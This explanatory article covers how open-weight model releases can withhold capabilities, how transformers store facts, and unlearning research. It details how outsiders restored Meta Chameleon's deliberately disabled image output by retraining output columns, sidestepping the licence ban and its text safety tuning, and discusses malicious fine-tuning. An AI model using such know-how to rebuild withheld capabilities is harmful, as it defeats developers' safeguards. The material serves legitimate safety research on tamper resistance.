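# What an open-weight release can withhold: output channels versus knowledge spread through shared weights

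## What a model's weights contain and what it means to withhold some of them

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Together with a short program that specifies the order of the arithmetic, they make up the whole model. A model offered only through an interface stays on its developer's servers, and users see only what it returns. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that users can modify open weights arbitrarily, run them without oversight and share them irreversibly. The paper compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found an update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI did not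 have that option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

A developer who is worried about one capability can publish most of a model's weights and withhold the rest. Whether this removes the capability depends on where it sits in the model. Image and voice output rely on parameters that are used for nothing else. Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network is commonly thought to share its parameters with everything else the model has learned. Judging either claim requires knowing something about the parts of a model.

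### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The number selects a row of several thousand values from the embedding table, and that row becomes the starting internal state for the token's position in the text. Every later part of the model takes its input from this state and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running state the residual stream.

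The state then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. It computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" and a "value" for each position it may draw on, compares the query with the keys, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Its first matrix expands the state into a much larger set of numbers, the neurons. A simple nonlinear function damps some of the neurons, and a second matrix returns the result to the original size.

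Neither block overwrites the state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the state that enters the layer and h″ the state that leaves it. After the last layer, then, the state is the original embedding plus the sum of everything that all the blocks have added along the way. The output layer multiplies this final state by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, which yields a score for every token that might come next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

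The backbone is the stack of shared layers between the embedding table and the output layer. An output channel is the set of parameters that turns the backbone's internal state into one kind of output. The output channel for text is little more than the output layer.

Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a variant called mixture-of-experts. Instead of a single MLP, a layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The basic design doesn't assign subjects to experts, so there may be no chemistry expert for a developer to delete. Any division of labour emerges during training unless a designer imposes one. *MoMa* (2024) describes a model in which some experts handle image tokens and others handle text.

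### A word and a piece of a picture

*HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) describes an open-weight model, Omni for short, that accepts and produces text, images and sound. Omni is an example of where text and image processing diverge. Its backbone has 36 layers, and its internal state is 4,096 values wide.

A picture that a user supplies enters through a vision encoder, a separate network that converts patches of the image into lists of values. A small adapter, in this case a single linear layer, then translates those lists into the form that the backbone accepts. Sound enters through an encoder and adapter of its own. (The word adapter also has a second use, for a pair of thin matrices that modify a larger one cheaply. The small speech model in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) has low-rank adapters of this sort, so that several streams of audio codes can share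 one table.)

To let Omni output images and sound, its developers added codes for pieces of images and sound to the list of tokens, as if they were extra words. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a red barn. The token "barn" selects its row in the embedding table, passes through the 36 layers and contributes to the scores for the next token. At some point image codes get the highest scores, and the program picks one and feeds it back in as the next input. That code has a row in the same embedding table and passes through the same 36 layers, where each attention block can use the state computed for "barn". The same output layer then scores the next code.

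Up to this point, the word and the piece of picture have taken the same route. Turning a text token into text now takes only a lookup in a list of spellings. The image codes, 729 of them in a 27-by-27 grid, go to a separate two-billion-parameter decoder, which generates the pixels. The decoder receives only these codes, not the user's request. It supplies textures and fine detail, but the backbone has already determined that there should be a barn and that it should be red. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that Meta's Chameleon model also emits image tokens, 1,024 per picture, and relies on a separate component to turn them into an image.

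Speech in Omni follows the same pattern, at 25 codes per second. The codes carry little information about who is speaking, so the audio decoder also takes a speaker embedding, a list of values computed from a reference recording. Other designs have more components dedicated to speech. MiniMind-O, for example, has a separate speech module with four transformer layers, which takes its input from the main model's internal states.

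A developer who wanted to publish Omni without picture output could therefore leave out two obvious parts. One is the pixel decoder, without which a user gets a list of code numbers and no picture. The other is the set of entries for image codes in the embedding table and output layer, without which the model cannot output an image code at all. Such entries are a small part of the model. The 6,561 audio codes, for example, take up about 27 million values in the embedding table (6,561 times 4,096), out of some eight billion parameters in total. Either omission would remove only the last step in producing a picture and leave what the backbone has learned about pictures in place. The NAVER team first trained only the new entries, with the layers frozen, but then trained all the parameters together on 2.3 trillion tokens, most of them image tokens.

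### Withholding, suppression and the words for removal

Withholding means leaving parameters out of the released files. A developer can do this by deleting a chosen set of parameters from a finished model, which is called excision. Excision requires localization, which means finding, or creating through training, a small set of parameters on which a given piece of knowledge or skill depends.

Suppression means training a model not to show a capability while still releasing the parameters that support it. A familiar example is a model that declines to answer questions about nerve agents. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, observes that suppression can act on the input, the internal state or the output scores, and presents it as the pragmatic alternative because true removal is so hard. In an open release, anything outside the model provides little protection. Input and output filters are,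 as Casper and colleagues put it, trivial for a user to disable, since the user decides which programs to run.

Unlearning falls somewhere between the two. In most safety research, it means changing a trained model's parameter values so that the model no longer shows some knowledge. All the parameters remain, and testing is needed to tell whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this usage in *Position*. In the older, stricter sense, unlearning starts with training data D and a precisely specified part of it, F, and succeeds only if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. "Make the model ignorant of bioweapons" does not specify such an F, because where to draw the line between weaponization and ordinary chemistry is a policy decision. Their objection is fair, but the broad sense is now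 too common to avoid, so the word "unlearning" alone does not guarantee that knowledge has been removed.

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a subject before training, so the model never learns about it from them and there is nothing to delete afterwards. But mistakes in choosing what to remove are expensive to correct once the model is trained. Casper and colleagues also caution that a model may be able to infer part of what is missing from the harmless documents that remain.

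All of these methods target a capability, which can mean either knowledge or skill. Knowledge here means facts, such as which proteins a virus needs to enter a cell. Skill is the ability to carry out a task, such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program, trying to exploit it and changing the approach when the attempt fails. A skill can survive the removal of the texts it was learned from. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capabilities" for competence that comes from a body of training data but extends beyond the examples in it. In their illustration, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions that it had no right to use and must later remove their influence. The treated model may fail to reproduce any of those solutions and still be better at mathematics for having been trained on them. Facts that have been removed can also be restored if the model still reads and reasons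 well, because a user can paste a textbook chapter into the prompt.

The usual benchmark for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, its developers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge and removed questions that experts judged sensitive. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

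The multiple-choice format further limits what WMDP can measure. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than producing it unprompted, and neither resembles working out why a cell culture has died or keeping an intrusion going on a real network while its defenders respond. WMDP tests knowledge, along with some code reading in the cyber part, and gives little evidence of skill. A score near 25% also cannot show whether the knowledge is absent from the model or merely blocked, so Yoon and colleagues class the benchmark as a measure of suppression.

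Researchers use a relearning test to tell whether knowledge is absent from a model's weights or only blocked from its output. They train the treated model further on a modest amount of relevant or even unrelated text, and record how much text it needs to regain the capability. They then need to compare the result with another model's, preferably one that never had the knowledge. If the treated model recovers much faster, some trace of the knowledge had remained in its weights. Researchers measure the retraining in different units, such as training steps, examples, tokens or computing power, so a model that one team calls "resistant" may not meet another team's definition.

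### The argument against withholding knowledge

The case against withholding hazardous knowledge starts from the premise that a developer can remove a capability without degrading the others only if it depends on parameters the others don't need. Omni's pixel decoder meets this condition because it plays no part in writing text, so deleting it leaves every text answer unchanged. A question about a dangerous virus, by contrast, uses the same embedding table, attention and MLP blocks, and output layer as a question about baking bread, and the model answers both in ordinary text. In ordinary training, documents on every subject adjust these shared layers, and nothing in the procedure rewards keeping knowledge of dangerous subjects separate.

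Research on internal representations lends this some support. Barez and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents far more features, or internal counterparts of concepts, than its state has dimensions. The features would then have to overlap, and a single neuron would help encode many unrelated concepts. Deleting the neurons involved in virology would therefore damage whatever else they help encode.

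Dangerous and useful subject matter also overlap. Li and colleagues distinguish general biology, which they want to keep, from expert-level virology, which can lead towards weapons, and from the weapons themselves. Most of that expert-level virology also serves vaccine research, and attackers and defenders in computer security rely on largely the same knowledge. So even a developer who knew exactly where the weights stored each fact could not cleanly separate the dangerous knowledge from the useful. If the developer removes only a narrow set of facts, the model still knows the surrounding science so well that a little further training can fill the gap. Removing enough to prevent this would take out useful science too.

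The weakest step in this argument is inferring that facts depend on the same weights because tokens pass through the same weights. Every token passes through the whole backbone (or, with experts, a selection of it), but a given fact might still depend heavily on a small fraction of those weights. Finding out which ones requires experiments, not just knowledge of the architecture. Superposition is also still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues describe it as a consequence of what ordinary architectures permit, which a designer could constrain. If so, entanglement results from how developers usually train models, and a developer who planned to withhold something might train differently. Overlap in subject matter is harder to avoid, because vaccine researchers need some of the facts a developer might want to withhold, whatever the architecture.

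### Three questions for any proposal

Any proposal to withhold parameters has to answer three questions:

1. Does the capability fail without them?
2. Does the rest of the model still work?
3. What would it cost an outsider to rebuild them from what was released?

Withholding Omni's pixel decoder removes its image output and leaves its text unchanged. An outsider trying to rebuild the decoder would have a substitute to start from, because Omni's image codes come from a tokenizer that other researchers had already published along with decoders for it.

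Tests of the first two kinds use the model as released, so it can get perfect results on them even if an attacker could rebuild the missing knowledge with almost no effort. Even proof that the weights hold no information about a set of harmful documents would not show how much effort rebuilding takes. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that two models can contain equally little information about those documents yet differ in how their predictions shift when someone adjusts the parameters, which determines how far an attacker's training gets. General knowledge that transfers to the missing subject can also reduce the work.

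When a model is served through an interface, the developer controls most of what a user would need to rebuild what was withheld. It can prevent customers from training the model further, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and patch the model. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning chiefly for this setting, with the provider applying it before serving the model. Split deployment is an intermediate arrangement that keeps some layers on the developer's servers and gives users the rest. Casper and colleagues write that even in this arrangement, nobody understands well how the effort needed to reconstruct the hidden layers depends on the model's size or the share that stays hidden.

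An outsider with open weights has everything except the missing piece, and can train, measure and try again in private for as long as their money and patience last. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of such a model must consider its harms after malicious fine-tuning (further training for a harmful purpose). How much protection a given level of difficulty provides depends on who is trying to rebuild the missing piece, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that the developer cannot control outsiders' resources or goals. The work may also need to be done only once, because whoever rebuilds the missing parameters can publish them, and everyone who already has the rest of the model then needs to download only one more file.

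## How image and voice output can be withheld, and how it has been rebuilt

How much a developer gains by withholding image or voice output depends on how the model produces it. Some models have a complete image generator attached to the language model, and the developer can leave the generator out of the release. In others, the layers that predict words also predict pieces of images, and very few parameters serve image output alone. Meta's Chameleon has the second design. Meta released it without image output in June 2024, and outsiders had restored that output by July.

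### What each design lets a developer leave out

*ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to build a model that both reads and produces pictures. Developers take an existing language model, put a vision encoder in front of it and attach a diffusion model behind it. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture emerges, guided by values from the language model. If the developer withholds the diffusion model, an outsider can restore picture output by training a generator that accepts the same guidance, or by training a layer that translates the guidance for a public generator. The outsider can also have the language model write a caption and give it to any public image generator. The resulting picture may fit the conversation less closely, but it will be good enough for many purposes.

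A developer could also withhold the adapter, the thin layer that translates between a backbone and an encoder or decoder. *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, on the ICLR Blogposts site, gives the example of LLaVA, which projects the features from a vision encoder into the width of the language model. LLaVA uses its adapter for input, and a model with an attached image decoder needs a similar layer for output. The components on either side of an adapter can't work together without it, but its small size makes it easy to replace. A single linear layer between an encoder 1,024 values wide and a backbone 4,096 values wide has about 4.2 million parameters. Someone who has both components can train only the missing layer, using captioned pictures. Withholding an adapter alone should therefore delay a rebuild only briefly.

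Meta trained Chameleon from the start as one transformer on both text and pictures, rather than building it on a diffusion model or an already trained language model. An image tokenizer converts pictures into codes and back. Its encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest one in a fixed codebook, and passes on only the codebook numbers. Its decoder turns a grid of these numbers back into pixels. According to the *Chameleon* page from Hugging Face, which hosts models and maintains the Transformers software library for running them, the codebook has 8,192 entries and a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. Each code therefore stands for a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels.

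As with Omni, a developer can withhold the decoder, the output layer's columns for image codes, or both. To accept pictures, the model still needs the encoder and the embedding table's rows for image codes. Some transformers use one matrix as both the embedding table and the output layer, so removing image output from that matrix would also stop the model from accepting pictures. Hugging Face's page shows that Chameleon keeps two separate matrices, so Meta could damage the output layer and leave the embedding table intact.

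With a model like Omni, a developer could withhold the audio decoder, which would leave the model unable to speak. A narrower option would be to withhold only the encoder that computes speaker embeddings from reference recordings, and to supply a few ready-made embeddings with the model. The model would still speak, but only in the voices supplied, so a user could not give it a recording of a particular person and have it imitate that person's voice.

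### What Meta left out of Chameleon

Meta (2024) announced the release of two Chameleon models on 18 June 2024, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, under a research-only licence. A month earlier, the company had published a paper about a model that could take in and produce any mixture of text and images. The public versions accepted both but produced only text. Meta wrote that it had tuned them for safety, that risks remained, and that it was "not releasing the Chameleon image generation model" for the time being.

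That wording suggests a separate image model that stayed at Meta. The published files don't fit this description well, because they contained the whole backbone, including everything it had learned from predicting image codes. Anole's developers, whose work is discussed next, plotted the numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model's output layer as a heat map. They report on ICLR Blogposts that the numbers for image codes were noticeably abnormal, as if someone had added noise to them. The matrix was full size, but the columns needed for pictures held unusable values, so in effect Meta withheld the trained ones. This is an inference from the files, as Meta's announcement did not explain how it had removed image output. The repository's introductory file, in a copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, lists inference code, a viewer and evaluation prompts without mentioning that anything is missing.

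Part of the barrier was only software. The official Transformers library did not support Chameleon with image output, according to the *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline* from Align-Anything, an open-source project for fine-tuning models that handle several kinds of data. The project's developers used a modified copy of the library instead.

Sources conflict on whether Meta released the pixel decoder. In *Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, the user kowaides asked how to test the tokenizer's reconstructions and was told that Meta had not released the decoder and that a different lab had trained one. But SourcePulse's *Lumina-mGPT by Alpha-VLLM*, a directory entry for an image generator built on Chameleon, includes instructions to download the tokenizer's weights from Meta, and generating pictures requires the tokenizer's decoder. Chern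 and colleagues trained only output columns and still generated pictures, so they must have obtained a working decoder. Probably Meta's own download included the complete tokenizer and the version converted for the Transformers library had only the encoder, though Meta's announcement leaves this unclear.

Because the public model accepts pictures, the release had to include the tokenizer's encoder. Anyone can run ordinary photographs through that encoder and collect the codes it produces, and these pairs of photographs and codes are the data needed to train a decoder. If the reply to kowaides is right, another lab had already trained one.

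### Anole and the teams that followed

Chern and colleagues reasoned that Chameleon's layers should already be able to predict image codes, because the training data had contained both text and pictures. They froze everything except the output layer's columns for image codes and trained those on 5,859 pictures from an art subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. Training took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors. On their project page, *Anole*, they report about six million image codes, which is consistent with 1,024 per picture.

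They give the number of trained parameters as fewer than 40 million, and the dimensions bear this out. Chameleon's internal state is 4,096 values wide, so every column has 4,096 numbers, and

8,192 × 4,096 = 33,554,432

which is 0.48% of 7 billion. (The range of token numbers on ICLR Blogposts covers 8,194 tokens, not 8,192. The two extra columns would add about 8,000 parameters.)

The resulting model, Anole, produced images of a steaming cup of coffee beside a croissant and of dinosaurs walking through Times Square, as well as recipes with a picture for each step. Chern and colleagues evaluated it only by showing examples. They gave no benchmark scores for the images, or for text before and after the training, although they had aimed to leave the text abilities unharmed. The method gives some assurance that those abilities survived, because the layers and the text columns did not change.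 A text token gets the same score as before, and the only possible difference is that an image code now outscores it.

The Align-Anything team got image output from the same 7-billion-parameter model by training its output layer on about 4,600 pictures from LAION's art collection, though elsewhere on the page they write that they used the full collection. *Align Anything* (2024) describes a project that already supports Chameleon and many other models, so the experiment needed little that was new. The team then trained the model further on examples that mix text and pictures, and had GPT-4o compare the result with Anole on 500 tasks. It won 240, lost 175 and tied 85, a win rate of 57.8% excluding ties. The comparison mostly measures the effect of the extra training, and little can be learned from it about the restored columns. A third group, Alpha-VLLM, trained its own image generator, Lumina-mGPT,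 starting from the released Chameleon, according to a model card on Hugging Face.

Meta also set a legal barrier. Its *Chameleon Research License* (2024) forbids users "to enable functionality disabled by Meta", a general clause that doesn't mention images. Chern and colleagues still published Anole's weights, training code and data, for research use only and under Chameleon's licence. A licence can deter companies and universities, but someone who wants to use a capability for harm has no reason to obey it.

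Meta had safety-tuned the public models for text output, and that tuning did not carry over to the restored image channel. Chern and colleagues warn that they did nothing to align Anole's image generation and ask users to be careful. This is an easily overlooked drawback of withholding. If Meta had released the image channel, it could have trained the model to avoid some kinds of picture, and a user would have had to undo that training to get them. Outsiders who rebuild a channel may not add any restraints.

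Chameleon does well on two of the three questions for any proposal. The public model produced no pictures, and Chern and colleagues found in their own tests that it remained strong at text and at reading images. It does very badly on the third question, because its image output was easy to rebuild.

### Why four processor-hours were enough

The output layer gives image code k the score

s_k = w_k · h

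where h is the backbone's final state, w_k is the column for code k, and the dot means that the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The program then converts the scores into probabilities,

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the code that actually comes next in a picture, and it does so by minimizing −log p for that code. With the layers frozen, h is a fixed list of 4,096 measurements at each position, and only the columns can change. Each example moves w_k in proportion to

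(y_k − p_k) h

where y_k is 1 for the correct code and 0 for all the others.

This is logistic regression with many classes, a standard statistical method far older than language models. Its error function is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The method works well if the measurements already separate the right answers from the wrong ones, as they did in Chameleon. Before releasing the model, Meta had trained the backbone to produce a final state from which one set of columns could predict the next image code. Anole only had to find another set that did the same job, with about 730 examples per code on average.

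The developers later trained the same columns on only four pictures, all of faces, until the error stopped falling, as they describe on ICLR Blogposts. The model then produced camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. Four pictures contain 4,096 codes, so at least half of the 8,192 columns had no example of when to use their code. The shape of a camel cannot have come from four faces, and the developers concluded that it was already in the frozen layers.

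However, training may not have rebuilt the columns from nothing. It began from the values in Meta's file, and the heat map showed something like noise on top of the columns rather than blank columns. If traces of the original numbers survived under the noise, part of the apparent rebuilding was just removing noise. A run that started from random columns would distinguish the two explanations, but the developers don't describe one. The doubt applies mainly to the result with four faces, because six million tokens are plenty for fitting columns from nothing if the backbone supplies good measurements.

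### What the backbone had not learned

The same developers also found limits to training only the columns. They raised the number of training pictures from 6,000 to 30,000 and saw no noticeable improvement. A night scene that was supposed to include pedestrians had none. Adding 100,000 pictures from JourneyDB, a collection of high-quality synthetic images, improved faces and waterfalls, but the model still left out a guitar named in the prompt. It consistently did well on some subjects, such as animals, and poorly on others, even when the new training pictures included them. The developers' explanation is that training the columns can draw out knowledge already in the frozen layers but can add little to it.

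To add knowledge, the developers also had to train the layers, which was much harder. Training all the parameters with the data and settings that had worked for the columns alone gave only striped images. In another attempt, the training error fell from about 5 to 0.005, but the pictures became chaotic. The developers made progress by adding a second error term that compares the whole generated picture with the original in the tokenizer's feature space. They report that a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model scored above 0.39 on GenEval, a benchmark of whether a picture contains what the prompt specifies, and they consider this comparable to the version that Meta kept. An outsider could therefore get rough pictures in half an hour, but needed much more experimenting to get pictures about as good as Meta's. The same short training on the larger Chameleon gave richer pictures and a GenEval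 score about 10% higher.

NAVER's work on Omni gives an idea of how much training is needed when the backbone must first learn about pictures. The team trained all the parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, nearly 400,000 times Anole's six million. The comparison is loose, since NAVER was also teaching the model to read pictures and handle sound, and wanted a finished product. Even so, it is hard to explain so large a gap by differences in ambition alone. Most of the training goes into what the layers learn, and Meta had already done that training and published the result.

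Meta could have made image output harder to rebuild by changing the layers. It could have trained a version of Chameleon that takes in image codes but never has to predict them. Training would then have put less pressure on the backbone to arrange its final state around the next piece of a picture, though how much less is uncertain, because a model that reads pictures well must represent much of their content anyway. Meta could also have trained the model further on text. When Anole's developers trained all of its parameters on text alone, the model lost its image abilities, including the ability to read pictures, which Meta wanted to keep. The loss would also count as suppression until a relearning test showed otherwise, and the developers did not report how quickly the model could relearn those abilities.

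### Withholding a voice encoder

Chern and colleagues restored Chameleon's image columns by training a thin layer on the backbone's final state, but this method would work poorly for the encoder that computes speaker embeddings. In Omni, the audio codes carry little information about who is speaking, so the backbone can produce them without learning how to summarize a voice. Its final state would therefore give a thin layer little useful information about the voice. The missing encoder is a network with its own learned function, which someone has to train again or get from elsewhere.

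Leaving out the voice encoder should work well as long as nobody replaces it. The model can't imitate a new voice from a recording, but it speaks as well as before in the voices supplied. The difficulty of replacing the encoder depends mainly on where the developer got it. If it is a published one, an outsider can download it, and the developer has withheld only its name. If the developer trained it privately, the outsider needs recordings of many speakers and has to match embeddings that only this audio decoder uses. The released decoder makes this easier because it was trained to respond to those embeddings, so the outsider can use it to test whether a candidate encoder produces the right ones. The work could take far more than Anole's four processor-hours, but it would still take much less compute than training the whole model.

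As with pictures, a determined user may not need the missing part. The user can have the model speak in a supplied voice, then use a separate voice-conversion program to change the recording to another voice. By withholding the encoder, the developer prevents its own release from making imitation a single step. That may be worth doing when the alternatives are clumsy or slow, but it becomes less useful as public voice tools improve.

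## What research shows about where a model stores facts and skills

In Chameleon, each image code has its own numbered column in the output layer, so Meta could pick out the columns to spoil. But nothing in a model's files labels the parameters that hold a fact, so a developer who wants to leave out what a model has learned about a virus must first find where that knowledge is stored. Researchers have been looking for facts inside language models since about 2020, and most have worked with harmless ones, such as which city a landmark is in.

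### Feed-forward blocks as a memory

Well over half of a typical transformer's parameters are in its MLP, or feed-forward, blocks, and the search started there. Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), compared such a block to a key-value memory, a store that checks a query against a list of keys and returns the values attached to the keys that match. The block's first matrix contains one key for each neuron, and the second contains one value for each. With constant terms left out, the block computes

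MLP(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n, where a_i = φ(k_i · x)

Here x is the incoming state, k_i is the key of neuron i, v_i is its value and φ is the nonlinear function. When the state resembles a key, k_i · x is large and the block adds a large amount of v_i to the state. These keys and values are separate from those in the attention block. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text, and that its value represents the tokens that tend to come next.

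The patterns can be shallow. One key responded to periods of time that end with the letter "a", an example that Niu and colleagues repeat in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). Researchers still use the comparison to key-value memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that these neurons are nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break an internal state into features that people can interpret.

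In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that particular neurons express particular facts. They treated a fact as a triple, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). They gave the model a sentence with the last item blanked out and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. Suppressing the neurons that contributed most made the model express the fact more weakly, and amplifying them made it express the fact more strongly.

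If each fact depended on a handful of neurons, a developer could delete those neurons before release. Dai and colleagues tried erasing facts, but only as a preliminary case study. They also left open how knowledge neurons interact and whether a model can use a fact stored this way to reason, rather than just to fill in a blank.

### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the internal states that a model needs to recall a fact. The method corrupts the model's representation of the fact's subject, restores one internal state at a time, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

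Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for one fact in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters. The prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the right answer is "Seattle". Tracing takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the internal state at every token and every layer.
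2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at one chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites the damaged state with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual. The researcher repeats this for each combination of token and layer, which produces a grid of results.

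Hase and colleagues score each restoration as

recovery = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

A state that brought "Seattle" back to 0.46 would score about one half. A high score means the clean state carries enough information about the Space Needle for the rest of the model to produce the answer, even though everything around that state is still damaged.

Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, answered correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Two regions of the grid stood out. One was the last few layers at the prompt's final token, where the model is about to answer anyway. The other, more surprising region was the middle layers at the subject's last token, well before the model has read what the question is. Restoring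 the state at layer 15 for that token raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed, though an appendix gives a smaller gain, to 15.0%. When Meng and colleagues instead chose the best layer separately for each fact, the average rose to 19.5%.

They then restored only what particular blocks had added to the state. At the subject's last token, the MLP blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention blocks for 1.6. They concluded that middle MLP blocks recognize the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

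The 6.6 points came from restoring ten neighbouring MLP blocks at once. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over many layers. Ten MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL contain about 205 million parameters, or 13% of the model, so tracing narrows the search for a fact only to a large region. The region also varies, and the decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, in both cases the first word of the name.

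### Rewriting one fact

Tracing follows internal states, which exist only while the model is running. To test whether the weights that produce those states store the fact, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second matrix of a single MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer. In GPT-2 XL, they edited the block in layer 18.

ROME treats this matrix, W, as a store for many associations at once. Each subject produces a key k, which is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and W turns k into the value Wk. To insert a fact, ROME first averages the subject's key over several texts. It then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes phrases such as "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

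W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C, estimated from Wikipedia, is a matrix that records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the edited matrix now returns the new value for the subject. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, a number that is close to zero if q is unlike k by this measure and larger if the two keys overlap.

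The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each with rephrased versions and prompts about similar subjects. They counted an edit as successful if the model afterwards gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. The edit should not change answers about similar subjects, and for these the model still preferred the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one block also succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

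Some edits carried over to related text. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe a model they had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about nearby sights, it suggested places in Rome. The knowledge-neuron method, which selects ten or fewer of the thousands of neurons in a block, did much worse in the same comparison. It succeeded on 28.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

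ROME is the best evidence that a small change to the weights can control a single fact, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could leave the fact out of a release. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 6,400 columns and 1,600 rows, or about 10 million numbers. Just 8,000 numbers fully describe the change, but adding it can alter all 10 million. The fact is a pattern spread across the whole matrix, along with the patterns for many other facts, so it has no entries of its own that a developer could delete.

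### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit from traces averaged across facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is stored, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where its own trace is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, tracing each fact and editing it at nine layers. Their rewrite score measured how much an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

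Trace strength did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of the rewrite score, in which the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8%. The usual methods edit layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their strongest traces outside that range, but the edits still worked on them.

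ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This weakens the 94.8% figure, but Hase and colleagues also tried methods and tasks on which scores varied more. Across four editing methods and five goals, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. It did best on an artificial task that copied the noise used in tracing. The task closest to withholding was erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, and there tracing added at most 0.3 points. The result also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

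Hase and colleagues think tracing is still informative, but about a different question from editing. A trace shows where a model carries information about a fact while it works out an answer, and an edit shows where someone can change that answer. The model's internal state passes through every layer, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what others contribute. A developer therefore can't rely on a trace to show where to delete a fact, or on a successful edit as proof that the original fact is gone.

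Niu and colleagues give a different argument against the knowledge-neuron thesis. They used the same kind of edits to change a model's grammar, such as whether it follows "this" with a singular noun. Few people would call that a stored fact, yet the method locates and alters it just as it does the capital of Canada. A successful edit therefore shows that MLP weights influence which word comes next, but doesn't settle whether they also store knowledge. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to delete knowledge, because if a neuron encodes only a pattern of wording, deleting it may prevent one phrasing of an answer but not others.

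### Aiming at the lookup

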